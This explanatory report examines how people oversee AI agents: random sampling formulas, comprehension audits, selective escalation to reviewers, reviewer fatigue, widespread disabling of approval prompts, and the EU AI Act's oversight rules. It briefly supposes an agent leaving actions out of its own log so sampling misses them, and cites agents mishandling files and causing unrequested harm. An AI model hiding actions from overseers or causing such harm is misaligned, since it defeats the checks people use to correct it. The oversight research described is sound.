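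Telling people not to use AI may not be enough. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite stricter warnings. The researchers solved the problem by switching to another recruitment platform and recording people's screens. An employer could turn the tools off for an afternoon, but engineers with deadlines would probably resent it.

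Experienced engineers can keep up a skill with a few hours of practice a week, but beginners need years of work to build it. An AI could do that work faster, and an employer has to pay for those years without knowing whether the trainee will stay.

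## How far does checking a sample go?

People who can't review everything an AI does can check a random sample to estimate how often it goes wrong, and the number of checks needed doesn't grow with the AI's output. But sampling stops few individual mistakes and is nearly useless against rare, catastrophic failures. To stop such a failure, a person has to see that particular case before the AI acts, so something has to flag it first.

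### How many checks does it take?

Suppose a share f of an AI's decisions are faulty. As with rare points in consultation replies, n random checks have a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of including at least one fault. Setting this equal to d, the chance the team wants, and solving for n gives the number of checks, rounded up:

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

The ten engineers whose agents finish 1,440 changes a day have time to check 120 of them for 20 minutes each.

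| Share of changes that are faulty | Checks for a 99% chance of finding one | Time at 120 checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 17 | Under a day |
| 1 in 20 | 90 | Under a day |
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 4 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 38 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 384 days |

The formula doesn't include the total number of changes, so if one change in 20 is faulty, 90 checks are enough whether the agents produce 1,440 changes or a billion. Sampling is therefore a scaling gain, because the team learns about more decisions from each check as output grows. The engineers also make the judgments themselves, and they have twice as long for each one as they would if they tried to check 240 changes.

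These numbers hold only if a reviewer recognises every fault. If the engineers catch only half the faults they look at, the team has to halve f in the formula, which raises the number of checks from 90 to 182. If all 90 sampled changes are sound, the team can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all changes are faulty, but it has little idea whether the true figure is 2% or zero.

### Rare failures

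At one fault in 10,000, the agents would produce about one faulty change a week. The team checks one change in twelve, so it would take 83 days on average to find the first fault, and by then about eleven others would have gone out undetected. If output grew tenfold and the fault rate stayed the same, the team could still find the first fault in 83 days on average without checking more changes, but about 119 faults would have gone out by then.

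That may be acceptable if a typical fault misplaces a button. But if one fault could destroy the customer database, the team would almost certainly discover it only after the database was destroyed.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or stops a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people look at results in aggregate and then retrain or redesign the system. Random sampling is mostly systemic oversight. It can reveal that an AI needs fixing, but the chance that a person checks any particular decision is only as high as the share of decisions reviewed.

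### Auditing what people understand

Sampling works best on problems that are common once they exist, such as engineers losing track of what their AI systems have built. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to detect this problem at companies that use AI to develop more AI. They build on Lin and colleagues' proposal that every overseer should keep a minimum level of understanding, and add consequences for falling short.

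Each audit covers one contribution, meaning a piece of work with a single purpose, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model trains. A contribution might include hundreds of code changes. Independent auditors who are as technically skilled as the company's own experts choose some contributions at random and others because they look important or show warning signs. They study the work without telling the people responsible, then call them to a meeting at short notice. To discourage stalling, the work goes on hold if the meeting doesn't happen in time.

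The meeting resembles an oral exam for a doctorate and might last ninety minutes. Staff can use software to find and display their work, but they have to answer the questions themselves. They must know in depth how they designed the system, how the code behaves and why they made their choices. They also need a good grasp of the results, but they don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody can do that reliably. Different people can answer different questions, as long as somebody understands each important part.

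The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for filling the gaps, or a failure. After a failure, the company can't release anything that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release and have to withdraw earlier releases. Teams can appeal, and managers are not allowed to punish anyone for a poor result.

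Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented team whose software runs experiments and automatically promotes the best model. The team leader explains the design well and tells the auditor that the software excludes any run that ends early. When asked to show where it does this, a colleague discovers that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore have won, and nobody in the room knows whether one has. The team fails, even though people had reviewed every code change and all the automated tests had passed.

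In a second invented example, an engineer gives a flawed argument for ignoring a strange result but understands the work and admits the flaw when questioned, so the team passes the audit. An audit can therefore confirm that people are able to judge the work without confirming that they judged it well.

There is some evidence that human reviewers are paying less attention to the changes they review. Bodkin and colleagues examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. In early 2024, human reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines on the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate was 1.8 for changes with no sign of AI use and 1.4 for changes with traceable AI use. The share of changes that somebody reviewed hardly moved, staying close to 80% where there was no sign of AI use, so tracking that share alone would not have revealed the decline.

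Regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code. The two figures cover different groups, but they suggest that reviewers write roughly as many comments as before, but on far more code. Some of the decline may be harmless, because the researchers counted automatically generated files as code, which need few comments.

### What audits cost and how people might cheat

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two outside auditors three months. The auditors would spend about 1,000 hours and the company's staff 150, or roughly 52 hours per audit in total. The sampling formula gives 22 audits a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of all contributions would fail. A company would need 90 audits for a 99% chance if only one in twenty would fail. Those audits would take about 4,700 hours, which is two or three people working for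 a year. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but finding people who are both qualified and independent would be harder.

Staff could cram before the meeting or memorise explanations that an AI wrote. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and auditors can mark down answers that sound rehearsed. Cramming would at least leave somebody who understands the work, though too late to have overseen it. The auditors may be lenient if they depend on the company for income or access. A company in a close race would also be tempted to weaken an audit that can halt its releases. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be outside rules that bind all the competitors.

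No AI company is known to have adopted or piloted comprehension audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. The grading rules are therefore untried, and nobody knows what share of contributions would fail.

### Sending only risky cases to a person

Rare disasters are easier to catch if people know where to look. Suppose all the one-in-10,000 faults are in the 2% of changes that touch the customer database. The engineers could review all 29 of those changes each day before release, in about a quarter of their review time. This is selective escalation, in which low-risk actions go ahead and only risky ones wait for a person. Unlike checking a random sample, it takes more time as output grows. If output tripled, reviewing the database changes would take 72% of the team's review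 time, and if it tripled again, it would take more than twice the time available.

Escalating fewer cases might also keep reviewers more alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Fixed rules and an AI model score each action for risk, and every action above a threshold goes to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of cases reaches a set capacity. Each further case then lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

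| Cases before the reviewer tires | Dangerous actions let through if every case goes to the reviewer | Let through at the best threshold | Share of cases sent at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who receives all 125 cases catches only one in five of the dangerous actions in roughly the last 60. If the reviewer is sent only about two-thirds of the cases, some dangerous actions never reach them, but they catch a larger share of those that do.

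Turan assumed this fatigue and did not measure it. The finding that sending everything is worse follows directly from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges. The exact percentages mean little, because one person decided which actions counted as dangerous and the AI was poor at scoring such hard cases. The model does show that a rule requiring a person to approve everything could make a system less safe if reviewers tire quickly enough.

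### Do real reviewers tire?

The Anthropic experiment comes closest to a measurement. Over a long session, the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands fell from about 17% to about 5%. That drop fits Turan's model, but the low starting rate doesn't, since even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. If all testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, the overall refusal rate would have been only about 17% instead of 13.6%, so fatigue explains a small part of the failure. Escalating fewer cases would help much more if it also made people take each one seriously, but the experiment didn't test whether it does.

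In everyday use, people often remove approval prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31 reports, the permission prompt gave users too little information. For example, a user might have to approve a script without seeing what it would do. Because all the reports describe cases where something went wrong, they don't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

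Even developers who review code carefully may approve an agent's actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than those who didn't. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and some may have reasonably decided that certain actions were safe. But an action such as deleting a file or reading a password may leave no trace in the code, so code review can miss it.

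Anthropic's classifier is a working example of selective escalation. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. Anthropic reviewed sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to use and another AI graded the harm, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

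### Who chooses the cases?

People disagree about which actions are risky enough to escalate. Turan had a language model imitate three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one rated 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one rated 87 safe. A company that uses an AI's risk scores without examining them adopts one of these attitudes, perhaps without knowing which.

Random selection avoids this problem as long as the AI can't predict which cases will be picked and the list they come from is complete. If an agent keeps its own log and leaves out an action, no sample of the log will include it.

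A team can escalate the changes an AI flags and also check a random sample of the rest to test the AI's choices. If the team examines 299 unflagged changes and finds no serious fault, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 has one. For fewer than one in 1,000, it needs 2,995 checks with no serious fault, which would take the ten engineers 25 days if they reviewed nothing else. The number of checks needed stays the same as output grows, but the team has to start again whenever the developer changes the model.

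People can also set the rules for escalation themselves. Reid and colleagues recommend letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending a person those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large impact, and any the AI is unsure about. Singapore's official framework for AI agents similarly calls for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything beyond limits the user has set. Some of these tests are easy to write down in advance, but whether an action is unusual or high-stakes often depends on the situation, so in practice an AI will probably decide.

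Graded oversight of this kind can be relaxed as an agent builds up a good record, and the sampling formula gives an idea of how long that should take. A record of 299 clean random checks justifies giving an agent some freedom where one failure in 100 would be tolerable, but it is far too short to justify letting the agent move large sums of money unsupervised.

Reid and colleagues would also limit how many cases each reviewer receives. When the queue exceeded the limit, the system would have to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. To find out what reviewers miss under pressure, they suggest working out the right answers to old cases with plenty of time, then comparing them with what reviewers catch at their normal workload. An organisation that did this at several workloads could replace Turan's assumed fatigue curve with a measured one.

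### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must be proportionate to a system's risks, its autonomy and how it is used. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, although Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify how well.

The article sets no general share of decisions that a person must examine. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a watch list, it requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

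None of this applies yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives Europe's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

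Whether checking a sample is enough may depend on those standards. If a hiring system wrongly rejected one applicant in fifty, an employer who checked 228 decisions chosen at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such mistake, and could then correct the system. The people it had already rejected would benefit only if the employer also reviewed their applications.
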